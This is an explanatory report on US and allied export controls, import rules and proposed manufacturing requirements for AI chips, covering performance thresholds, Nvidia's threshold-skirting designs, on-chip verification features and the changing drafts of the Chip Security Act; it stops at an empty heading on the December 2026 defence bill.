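# Manufacturing requirements and export and import restrictions as tools for making AI chip transactions compliant

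## What the three controls are and how they work together

Manufacturing requirements, export restrictions and import restrictions are legal tools a government can use to regulate how companies make and trade advanced AI chips. A manufacturing requirement obliges a chip maker to build a particular feature into its chips or the software that ships with them. An export restriction, in the form most relevant here, lets chips go abroad only to buyers who accept certain terms. An import restriction applies a similar test to chips entering a country. The United States has controlled exports of AI chips since October 2022. Combining such controls with required features and matching import rules is a newer idea. It relies on the facts that large AI projects need thousands of these chips and that very few companies can make them.

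### AI chips and why projects need so many

An AI chip is a specialised data-centre processor for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 or Blackwell series. AI chips differ from the graphics chips in gaming computers in their massive parallel processing and high memory bandwidth, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. They also exchange data much faster. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the H100's link speed as 900 gigabytes a second, against 64 for the RTX 4090, a gaming card of the same generation. Link speed matters because a large model does not fit on one chip. Engineers split its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) across many chips, which have to exchange results at every step.

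An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> a day. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took about 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, so ten H100s could do that training in a year. Shavit projected that a model with a trillion weights would take 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is 1.47 million days of work for one H100, which about 4,000 H100s could do in a year, or 16,000 in three months. Real projects need more chips or more time, because these figures are for chips that always run at full speed.

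So anyone who wants to train at that scale has to buy or rent chips in bulk, and bulk purchases leave evidence such as invoices, power bills and buildings. Running a finished model needs far less traffic between chips than training does, and Shavit accepted that someone could copy a model's weights undetected and run them on consumer hardware.

### From design to data centre

The leading US designers of AI chips have them made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TSMC cuts the wafers into dies. In a packaging process called CoWoS, it then sets each logic die, the part that calculates, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin silicon wiring layer. A server builder mounts the packaged chips on boards, often eight to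 a server, and sells the servers to a data-centre operator, either directly or through distributors. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is made roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaged roughly 8 weeks before.

The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with the description of the supply chain in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how countries could enforce AI agreements.

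| Step | Who does it | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | These four took over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Sole maker |
| Fabrication of advanced logic | TSMC | About 90% of world output |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three makers |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | No rival of similar scale or yield |
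| Server building and distribution | Many firms | Dispersed |

Control at the point of sale is possible because a few designers and one manufacturer account for most of the world's supply. A government with authority over these companies can set terms for that supply before it is spread among resellers. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise concluded that inspectors could track every new chip from fabrication to installation because there are so few plants.

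AI chips are easier to count at some production steps than at others. The four designers used only about 12% of advanced logic dies in 2025, since phones and personal computers take much of the rest, so an inspector at the fabrication line would have to pick out the AI chips from a much larger flow. Counting is easier at the packaging and memory steps because manufacturers produce both almost exclusively for AI, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out. That analysis puts the four designers' share of packaging lower, at 80–85% after TSMC expanded its capacity during 2025, but this is still far above their share of logic dies.

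The concentration may not last. The market researcher TrendForce, in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, said TSMC was only temporarily the near-sole supplier of the newest 3-nanometre chips, and expected some packaging orders to spill over to other firms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warned that the concentration could last only about as long as engineers need to develop and spread the most demanding verification features. It also doesn't cover every producer. China's Huawei sells AI chips of its own design and would not be bound by a rule that applies to Nvidia and AMD.

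### Export controls, by way of an example order

Suppose that a cloud company based in Malaysia, with no American parent, orders 10,000 Nvidia H200s for a new data centre. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory, so at full speed these chips could finish the trillion-weight training run above in 147 days. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, the site would draw about 10 megawatts, which is near the lower limit of what satellites can reliably identify as a data centre. The order is large for one buyer but only about 0.05% of the world's stock of frontier AI chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at 20.2 million.

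An export control requires a government licence before certain goods can leave a country or move on from one foreign country to another. Officials can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. For some destinations they apply a "presumption of denial", meaning they refuse by default. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for civilian goods with military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

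The chips in the Malaysian order might never enter the United States, since TSMC could make them in Taiwan and a server builder could ship them from there. The EAR still cover them. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR apply to all US-origin goods, wherever they are, and to certain goods made abroad with US technology. For advanced chips, the second category is very broad. Under what lawyers call a foreign direct product rule, it includes a chip that is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or that comes from a foreign plant whose major equipment is such a product, whatever the chip's destination.

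A seller needs a licence for a covered item only if another part of the rules requires one for that item and destination. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule BIS put into force on 19 November 2026 added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the countries for which sellers need licences, because of the risk of diversion. Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place, user or use that its licence does not allow, and smuggling is its most obvious form. The rule exempts qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent company if the seller reports the deal. The invented company does not qualify, so its supplier must apply for a licence.

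Three legal terms describe what can happen to the chips:

- An **export** is a shipment out of the United States.
- A **reexport** is a shipment from one foreign country to another. The delivery from Taiwan to Malaysia is one, and so is any later shipment from Malaysia to China. If the servers pass through Singapore on the way, the law still treats Malaysia as the destination.
- An **in-country transfer** is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. If the cloud company sells 2,000 of its chips to a neighbour in Kuala Lumpur, the chips have crossed no border, but the sale is a transfer and may need a licence.

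Whether a shipment is an export or a reexport can decide whether it gets a licence. In January 2026 BIS adopted a more favourable policy for licences to send H200s from the United States to China, on conditions that include testing by an independent laboratory in the United States. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), reexports of the same chips to China still face a presumption of denial. An H200 can therefore have a fair chance of a licence if it is shipped to China from California, but almost none if it is shipped from Malaysia.

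### Why each control needs the others

A licence for the Malaysian order could require the company to keep the chips at one address, file regular reports, admit inspectors and get approval before any resale. Such a set of terms is a compliance framework. But BIS would have to rely on the company's reports and an occasional visit to know whether the 10,000 chips were still there. Ansari identified this same weakness in present export controls. They depend on someone being able to check end use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop barred parties from renting equivalent computing power, but they provide no means of doing any of it.

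A verification feature is a function in a chip's hardware, firmware or software that lets an outside party check the chip's identity, location or use. For example, engineers can store a secret key in each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages that prove its identity. A server at a known location can then measure how long the chip takes to send a signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location verification before export. With such a feature, BIS can test compliance with a term that requires chips to stay at one address.

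The feature is of little use without the term, because a reading that puts a chip in Johor helps only if someone has recorded where the chip should be and what happens if it is elsewhere. Buyers also have reasons to dislike the feature. CSIS argued that embedded controls could send customers to suppliers that seem more neutral, and noted that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. A conditional sale gives buyers a reason to accept the feature by making it a condition of getting the chips. This works only while they cannot find a comparable chip without the feature.

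A manufacturing requirement binds companies that the government has power over. The government cannot order other foreign designers to change a product, but it can use import rules to keep the product out of its own market. How much pressure that creates depends on who the customers are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, own most of the world's AI computing power, and several of the biggest are American. A designer selling to their US data centres would have to build in the required feature, and might find it simpler to include it in every chip.

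In the Malaysian order, an American import rule would not stop the cloud company from buying unverified chips from a non-American supplier for use in Malaysia; only a Malaysian import rule could do that.

An import measure already accompanies the January 2026 export policy, though it serves a different purpose. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere. Chips from Taiwan that must go through an American laboratory before they can go to China would enter the country this way. The tariff makes this route more expensive and does not require any feature in the chip, but it shows how a government can apply an import rule and an export condition to the same shipment.

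### Two aims: where chips go and what they do

People propose these controls for two purposes. One is to stop chips from being diverted to barred countries and buyers, which requires officials to know where each chip is and who holds it. The other is to check compliance with rules on use, such as a ban on training models above a certain size without approval. For this, officials need to know what the chips have computed.

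Controlling where chips are located does not control who uses them. CSIS illustrated the critics' point with a chip in Singapore, which could serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor without moving. The Malaysian company could likewise pass every location check and rent all 10,000 chips to a firm in Beijing over the internet. The November 2026 rule addresses part of this problem by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to prevent circumvention through remote computing in third countries. Enforcing the rule requires knowing who the customers are, which location checks cannot show, but it does not require knowing what those customers train.

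Whom the controls bind also depends on their aim. Controls against diversion are one-sided, with one country denying chips to another. Rules on use can apply to a government's own companies, or to two rivals who each want proof that the other is keeping an agreement.

The second aim took its technical shape in 2023, in Shavit's proposal. Shavit compared the problem with that of uranium, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects to see which. The proposal had three parts:

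1. **On the chip**, firmware would save a snapshot of part of the model's weights at random moments and keep a short digital fingerprint of it.
2. **At the data centre**, the owner would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that this record could really have produced the snapshots. The check would take place on computers that both sides trusted, so that the owner's data stayed secret.
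3. **Through the supply chain**, governments would follow each chip from the factory to its final owner and enter it in a directory, so that nobody could assemble a hidden stock. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of the listed chips.

Shavit saw this partly as an alternative to export bans. The US controls of October 2022 barred sales outright, in part because nobody could tell a harmful training run from a harmless one. Shavit argued that if chip owners could prove what they had trained, governments might let chip makers sell again in markets that had been closed to them.

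The proposal is now more than three years old, and some parts of it are closer to practical use than others. Ansari's survey of April 2026 rated chip registries and software-based location checks as achievable in the near term, while proof of what a chip has trained still needed research. The number of chips outside any such scheme has also grown. Shavit worried about the hundreds of thousands that companies had already sold, many without the necessary security hardware, and judging by Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million, each year of delay quickly adds more. If BIS licensed the Malaysian order today, it could reasonably ask for technical proof of where the 10,000 chips are, but it would have to rely on the company's records and on visits to learn what they compute.

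## Deciding which chips are covered and under what legal power

BIS can attach terms to the Malaysian order only if the H200 is a controlled item and US law applies to a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia. A numerical test in the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods that may need an export licence, determines whether a chip is controlled. BIS gets its power to regulate the sale from a 2018 statute and a rule that extends that power to goods made abroad.

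### The US performance test

Category 3A090 of the list covers chips. Category 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain such chips, so a server with eight H200s is controlled because the H200 is. BIS's main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Chips usually work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying by bit length puts both speeds on one scale. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

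TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The industry counts each step as two operations because it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets usually include this doubling already, so a buyer can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts, excluding any based on speeds that depend on skipping zeros in the data.

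An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 989 by the bit length of 16 gives 15,824. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion, which gives 2,368.

The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. The H20 has a die of the same size and a density of 2.9. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

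| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The H100 has more than three times the TPP needed for the first row. The H20 falls outside every row because its TPP is just under 2,400 and its density is under 3.2. BIS introduced these thresholds in October 2023, and Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November 2026 rule shows no change to them.

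Without the density test, a designer could avoid the controls by splitting a large chip into smaller ones and selling more of them. An eighth of an H100 would have a TPP of only 1,978, but its density would still be 19.4, so 3A090.a would cover it. A tenth of an H100 would not be covered, because its TPP would be 1,582 and chips under 1,600 are not controlled at any density. The density test also makes it expensive to produce chips that stay under the limits. A chip with the H20's TPP needs at least 740 square millimetres of advanced silicon to keep its density below 3.2, which is almost as much silicon as an H100 uses, and it has only 15% of the H100's speed.

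### Chips designed to fit under the limits

The first version of the test, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), also set the threshold at 4,800, but it covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored just above 4,800 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it slowed the H100's links in the same way and sold the result as the H800.

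Slower links did not prevent large training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By then, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had replaced the old criteria with the simpler ones in the table above, which ignore link speed, and had brought both the A800 and the H800 under control.

The new rule still measured computing speed but no longer measured link speed. Nvidia's next design, the H20, cut computing speed and kept the H100's fast links. It also raised memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, from the H100's 3,350 gigabytes a second to 4,000. Running a finished model often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, so the H20 was much better at that work than one would expect from its TPP.

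In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with similar memory or link bandwidth. That July it said it would grant such licences. The government has since added memory bandwidth to its published rules. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China, in the Federal Register (2026), applies to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second.

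| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 test | Current test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not controlled | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Not controlled | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not controlled | Outside 3A090; letter of April 2025 |

Each time, Nvidia legally avoided the restriction by reducing the specifications that the rule measured and keeping the rest of the chip as powerful as it could. BIS took about a year to respond to the A800, and Chinese companies could stock up in the meantime. A government that publishes exact thresholds should expect products just below them, and it needs a quick way to restrict a chip that falls below them but still defeats the rule's purpose.

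### Where to draw the line

A low threshold covers more of these designs but also affects many more buyers. One public comment on the 2022 rule, summarised by BIS a year later, warned that smaller companies would either miss their obligations or "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales. Another commenter put the number of affected parts, software and technologies in the tens of millions. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could follow the rule, but it simplified the calculation. BIS also has to process the applications, and it expected 375 more a year from its January 2025 rule on chip factories, a manageable number for sales between large companies. A threshold that included ordinary gaming cards would cover millions of units, most of them irrelevant to large AI projects.

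If the threshold is high, buyers can assemble clusters of weaker chips that fall below it. The trillion-weight training run that would take about 4,000 H100s a year to complete would need about 27,000 H20s to finish in the same time. The extra chips and electricity would be expensive, but a large company or a state could manage it. As Ansari pointed out, export controls rest on the assumption that buyers cannot combine lower-performance chips in this way, but do nothing to prevent it. Exempting small sites has a similar weakness. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that several sites of around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, and that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres if a state was trying to hide one.

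Fixed thresholds also become stricter as chips improve. In 2022, the threshold of 4,800 TPP was just below the best AI chip on sale. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, and some gaming cards now exceed 4,800. BIS should raise the threshold over time if the aim is to deny a rival the best chips. But if the aim is to account for all the computing power that could train a large model, old chips still matter, because three A100s can do roughly the work of one H100.

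The less coverage requires, the lower the threshold can reasonably be. Registering a chip's serial number and owner is a small burden, so a government could require it even for fairly weak chips. Applying for a licence and admitting inspectors is a much larger burden, which is easier to justify for powerful chips or big orders.

### Exemptions

The current rule exempts most consumer cards. 3A090 does not cover a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker does not design or market it for data centres. Above that, the seller may be able to use a licence exception, in some cases after notifying BIS. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285, and the company produced a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The exemption makes sense for training, because gaming cards exchange data slowly, but it makes less sense for running finished models. It also depends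 partly on how a company markets its chip, which is easier to change than the chip's design.

An exemption for small purchases would spare universities and start-ups. BIS never enforced its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide but let many buyers take up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without one. The Malaysian order comes to 158 million TPP, so six companies could have split it and each stayed under the limit. To prevent this, officials would have to add up purchases across sellers and trace the buyers to a common owner.

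In October 2023 BIS asked for ideas for a different kind of exemption, based on a chip's physical limits. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but send no more than 1 gigabyte a second outside the group in at least one direction. That limit, 1/400 of the A800's link speed, would let the owner train small or medium models but not efficiently join many groups into a cluster for training a large one. It would work only if owners could not remove it, so BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent.

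### Licence conditions, regulations and statutes

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction. BIS can list controlled items, require licences and prohibit unlicensed shipments. ECRA also exempts it from the usual duty to publish a draft rule for comment, and the January 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published. Companies have asked for more notice, but BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

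The government can act under this authority in several ways, which differ in whom they bind:

| Instrument | Issued by | Binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory opinion | BIS | Nobody directly, though companies rely on it | Opinions of 2009 and 2014 on cloud computing |
| Licence condition | BIS | The licence holder and other parties to the sale | A term that keeps chips at one address |
| Letter to a company | BIS | The company that receives it | The H20 letter of April 2025 |
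| Regulation | BIS | Everyone who deals in the covered goods | The November 2026 rule |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Everyone it names, including BIS | ECRA |

A decision about what the law covers can matter for years. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the EAR. Data centres abroad could therefore rent Chinese companies remote access to chips that needed a licence to be shipped to China. The November 2026 rule narrowed that position. It sets the threshold for "significant" computing power at 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, and counts linked data centres together.

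A licence condition is the quickest way to require something new, because it needs no change to the general rules. But it binds only the parties to one sale, and BIS has to negotiate or impose it again for the next. A regulation covers everyone, but a later administration can drop it quickly. In May 2025, four months after BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the government announced that it would not enforce it, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the rule.

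The risk that a rule will be reversed is a particular problem for manufacturing requirements. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the more demanding on-chip mechanisms. A company has little reason to start if the requirement may be withdrawn before the product is ready. A statute takes longer to pass than an agency rule but is harder to reverse. The Chip Security Act, in the version reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export. It defines covered chips by reference to 3A090, 4A090 and any successor categories. Congress would set the requirement, but BIS could still change which chips it applied to by changing the thresholds in those categories.

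The bill applies only when a chip is exported or transferred abroad, so it is not a general manufacturing requirement. Nvidia could still sell chips without the feature to a data centre in Texas. ECRA's wording concerns exports and transfers, and it gives BIS no obvious power to forbid such a sale. Requiring the feature in every chip a US company designs, including those it sells at home, would probably need a new statute.

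### Chips made abroad

The foreign direct product rule brings Taiwanese-made chips under the EAR, and its reach has grown. In 2022 the version for advanced chips applied to goods bound for China and Macau. In 2023 BIS extended it to several dozen more countries, and to goods going anywhere if the company behind the purchase is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule now applies to all destinations. Morrison Foerster called it a major development that BIS kept this worldwide scope when it withdrew the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

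A foreign factory may not be able to tell whether the rule covers a chip. TSMC knows the size of a die and roughly how many transistors are on it, but a customer could lie about how fast the finished chip will be. In 2023 BIS told factories to be suspicious of orders linked to China or other listed countries if the product would combine more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory. Under a later BIS rule, a factory or packaging company must now presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless it can show otherwise. It can do this with performance figures from a designer that BIS approves or authorises. If the factory or an approved company does the packaging, confirming that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors is also enough (an H100 has 80 billion).

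Designers based in Taiwan and certain allied countries can count as authorised if they agree to give the factory information that it must pass to BIS. The United States can thus obtain information about foreign companies' chips through the factory that makes them. An amendment in the Federal Register gives these designers until 31 December 2026 before they must also apply for approval. The November 2026 rule removed some of the other ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that face a licence requirement.

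That is still different from telling those companies how to design a chip. If Congress required a location feature in every AI chip, Nvidia would have to comply even though TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan, because Nvidia is an American company and decides what goes into the design files and firmware. TSMC would make the new version.

A South Korean designer that also uses TSMC would have no such duty. Because TSMC uses American equipment, the designer's chips would fall under the EAR, so US officials could refuse a licence for them or grant one only for chips with the feature. But they could not order the designer to change its product, and they would have no influence over sales that needed no US licence.

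In practice, even that influence does not extend to Huawei. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend chips were probably made in breach of US export controls, and that companies using them anywhere risked penalties. The warning may deter a bank in Singapore that does business in the United States, but it has little effect on a data centre in China, where US officials cannot inspect or seize anything.

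### What other governments can require

Taiwan has direct authority over TSMC's plants on its territory. Its Foreign Trade Act lets officials require permits for exports of strategic high-tech goods. In June 2025 they added Huawei and the Chinese chip maker SMIC to the list of organisations that Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply with such goods. Taiwan could use these permits to require a feature in exported chips regardless of who designed them, including chips designed by a South Korean company.

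The Netherlands controls an earlier step by licensing exports of ASML's lithography machines. ASML has never shipped an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China, and since 2023 the Dutch government has also required licences for the more advanced of the older deep-ultraviolet machines. These powers affect where companies can build future chip factories, but they impose no requirements on the chips themselves.

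The EU has a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and national authorities license their export. The EU also regulates product design through its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security requirements for digital products sold in the EU, wherever they come from. The act is a precedent for making a design feature a condition of sale, though it does not require chips to report their location.

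China can require Huawei and other domestic designers to include any feature it chooses, and its 2020 Export Control Law lets it require licenses for their exports. Like the United States, it has also tried to apply its export controls to goods made in other countries. In October 2025 it announced controls on certain foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, but it suspended them the next month. No single government can impose the same feature on all AI chips. The United States and Taiwan together could cover most of the current supply, but only China could cover Huawei's chips.

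### The tests applied to the Malaysian order

The H200 has a TPP of 15,824, the same as the H100, so the chip falls under 3A090.a and the servers fall under 4A090. The sale needs a licence because Malaysia is one of the countries that the November 2026 rule added, and BIS could write a compliance framework into that licence without a new law. If the cloud company later rented the equivalent of 759 of its 10,000 chips to Chinese companies, it would pass the 12 million TPP threshold and need a further licence.

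If the company bought H20s instead, it would need about 66,800 of them to match the order's total TPP, and they would cost far more to house and power. But the H20 is outside 3A090, and the April 2025 letter concerned China and other countries under a US arms embargo. On the performance test alone, the seller would not need a licence to deliver them to Malaysia, so BIS would have no licence to attach terms to.

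## Requiring chip makers to build in verification features

BIS can make the licence for the Malaysian order depend on proof of where the 10,000 H200s are only if the chips can supply that proof. Nvidia has already built several of the necessary functions into its data-centre chips, mainly for customers who want to protect their data from the companies that host it. Other features would need new hardware. Since May 2025, the US debate over which features to require has centred on the Chip Security Act. Its sponsors have softened it several times, and chip-tracking requirements were added to the text of the annual defence bill in December 2026.

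### The features, from least to most demanding

The other verification features depend on each chip having a permanent identity. A serial number on a label or in ordinary memory is easy to copy, so an owner could sell a chip and pass off another device as the original. To prevent this, the maker gives each chip its own secret key at the factory, typically by blowing a pattern of microscopic fuses that nobody can reset. The maker also certifies a matching public key, which lets anyone check the chip's signatures but not forge them. To verify a chip, an inspector sends it a new random number, which the chip signs and returns. A valid signature proves that the reply came from that chip, provided nobody has extracted the key. Using a new number each time stops the owner from replaying an old reply.

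Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip, and an owner who could rewrite it might make the chip sign false reports. In a chip with secure boot, a small start-up program fixed in the circuits runs the firmware only if it has the maker's signature. Secure boot does not cover programs on the server's ordinary processor, so the owner has more chances to interfere with a location check that runs there.

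Signed firmware can still contain mistakes. If Nvidia fixes a fault that let owners fake their replies, an owner could reinstall the earlier version, which still carries a valid signature. Rollback protection prevents this by recording a minimum version number in the chip, often by blowing another fuse, so that the chip rejects anything older. It doesn't help if the owner never installs the update.

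Attestation lets an inspector check a chip's firmware remotely. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number together with the fingerprint, and the inspector compares the fingerprint with the maker's list of approved versions. A match proves which chip replied and which firmware it was running, but not where it was or what it was computing.

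Timing the chip's reply to a known server also gives a maximum distance between the two. This mostly requires software and server setup, since the identity key and attestation already make it hard for another device to answer for the chip.

All these checks fail if someone opens the chip and reads out its key. Tamper-evident packaging would show an inspector that this had happened. The simplest version is a numbered seal on the server. Makers of the security modules that banks use wrap the circuits in a fine mesh, and cutting the mesh erases the keys. A mesh would be harder to use on an H100, which gives off up to 700 watts of heat and sits in a server that technicians have to open for repairs.

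A basic usage log would count a chip's operations or hours of work and sign the total, which could reveal that chips declared idle had been running for months. Shavit's snapshots of model weights are a much more ambitious kind of log, and are among the methods Ansari judged to need more research.

An operating licence that expires would limit what a diverted chip can do. The chip would run at full speed only while it had a valid signed permit, which the owner would have to renew. Suppose each permit lasted 90 days, and someone smuggled 2,000 of the Malaysian company's chips to China just after a renewal. Those chips could do at most 180,000 chip-days of work before the permits ran out, about 12% of the trillion-weight training run described earlier. If the chips needed no permits, they could finish the run in two years. But each chip would need a clock or usage counter that its owner could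 not reset.

| Feature | On Nvidia's data-centre chips | What a requirement would take |
|---|---|---|
| Identity with a secret key | Yes, since the H100 | New design for chips without it |
| Signed firmware only | Yes | New design for chips without it |
| Rollback protection | Yes, on recent chips | Firmware update, if the chip has the fuses |
| Attestation | Yes, since the H100 | Software update, if the chip has a key |
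| Timed replies | Optional software | Software or firmware update, plus servers |
| Tamper-evident packaging | No | Seals at server assembly; new package for a key-erasing mesh |
| Usage logs | Readings for the owner, but no protected log | Firmware update for simple counts; research for proof of training |
| Expiring licences | No | Probably a new chip design |

A short deadline can rule out any feature that needs new hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a chip's logic die exists about 16 weeks before the chip ships. If a law took effect in 180 days, a company would have only about 10 weeks to change and test the die's design for chips shipping by then. Such a law could realistically require only software and firmware for existing chips.

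### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia has come close to offering such a feature voluntarily. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

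Customers choose whether to install the software. Nvidia planned to offer the location function first on its Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than the older generation that includes the H200. An honest company can use it to keep track of its stock, but a smuggler would not install it. The software would be much more useful to BIS if a licence required it, because BIS would then have a reason to investigate any chip that stopped replying.

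### How the Chip Security Act changed

Supporters of the act argue that BIS cannot keep up with smuggling using its present methods. One of them, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), cited reports that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025.

The May 2025 bill, in AGORA's copy, would require makers to fit covered chips with location verification before export. A July draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), began to loosen this requirement by doubling the deadline to one year and changing "outfitted with" to "secured by". The new wording made room for inspections, which can help secure a chip without being built into it.

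Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the May 2025 bill with the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, and assumed that industry pressure had lengthened the deadlines. If so, the pressure began early, because the July draft came eight months before the Semiconductor Industry Association's public letter against the bill. The bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, then proposed a still softer version as an amendment to the defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

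| Provision | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" | The same, to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
| First deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Inspections in place of a built-in feature | Not provided for | Accepted | Accepted |
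| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Final rule within one year "may" include it |
| Study of stronger features | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| Stronger features that Commerce finds appropriate | "Shall" require them within two years of the study | "May" require them | "May" require them |

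If the May 2025 text became law in December 2026, location verification would be due by June 2027 and any stronger features by December 2029. Under the March 2026 text, location verification would be due by December 2027, and Commerce could wait until December 2030 to require stronger features, or never require them. These are the latest dates the texts allow, and Rehman urged readers to press Commerce to move much faster.

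The change from "shall" to "may" matters less than it appears to, because the May 2025 bill already left Commerce discretion. Commerce had to require a stronger feature only if it found that feature appropriate, so a reluctant secretary could have found that none was. Under the later wording, Commerce could publish a finding in favour of a feature and still not require it.

The change in what the mechanism must establish is probably more important. Suppose the Malaysian company secretly sold 2,000 chips to a buyer in Thailand. A location check would reveal that the chips had left their approved site, but a check for diversion to a "destination of concern" might not. The June amendment defines that term as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce names. Unless Commerce had named Thailand, a mechanism could meet the requirement by confirming only that the chips were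 not in China or another listed country. With such a mechanism, BIS could learn of the sale only if the chips moved on to one of those countries.

The May 2025 bill also directed Commerce to study ways of verifying workloads and of changing how illicitly acquired chips function. The June amendment lists neither, though it lets Commerce study any other method it considers appropriate.

### The defence bill of December 2026

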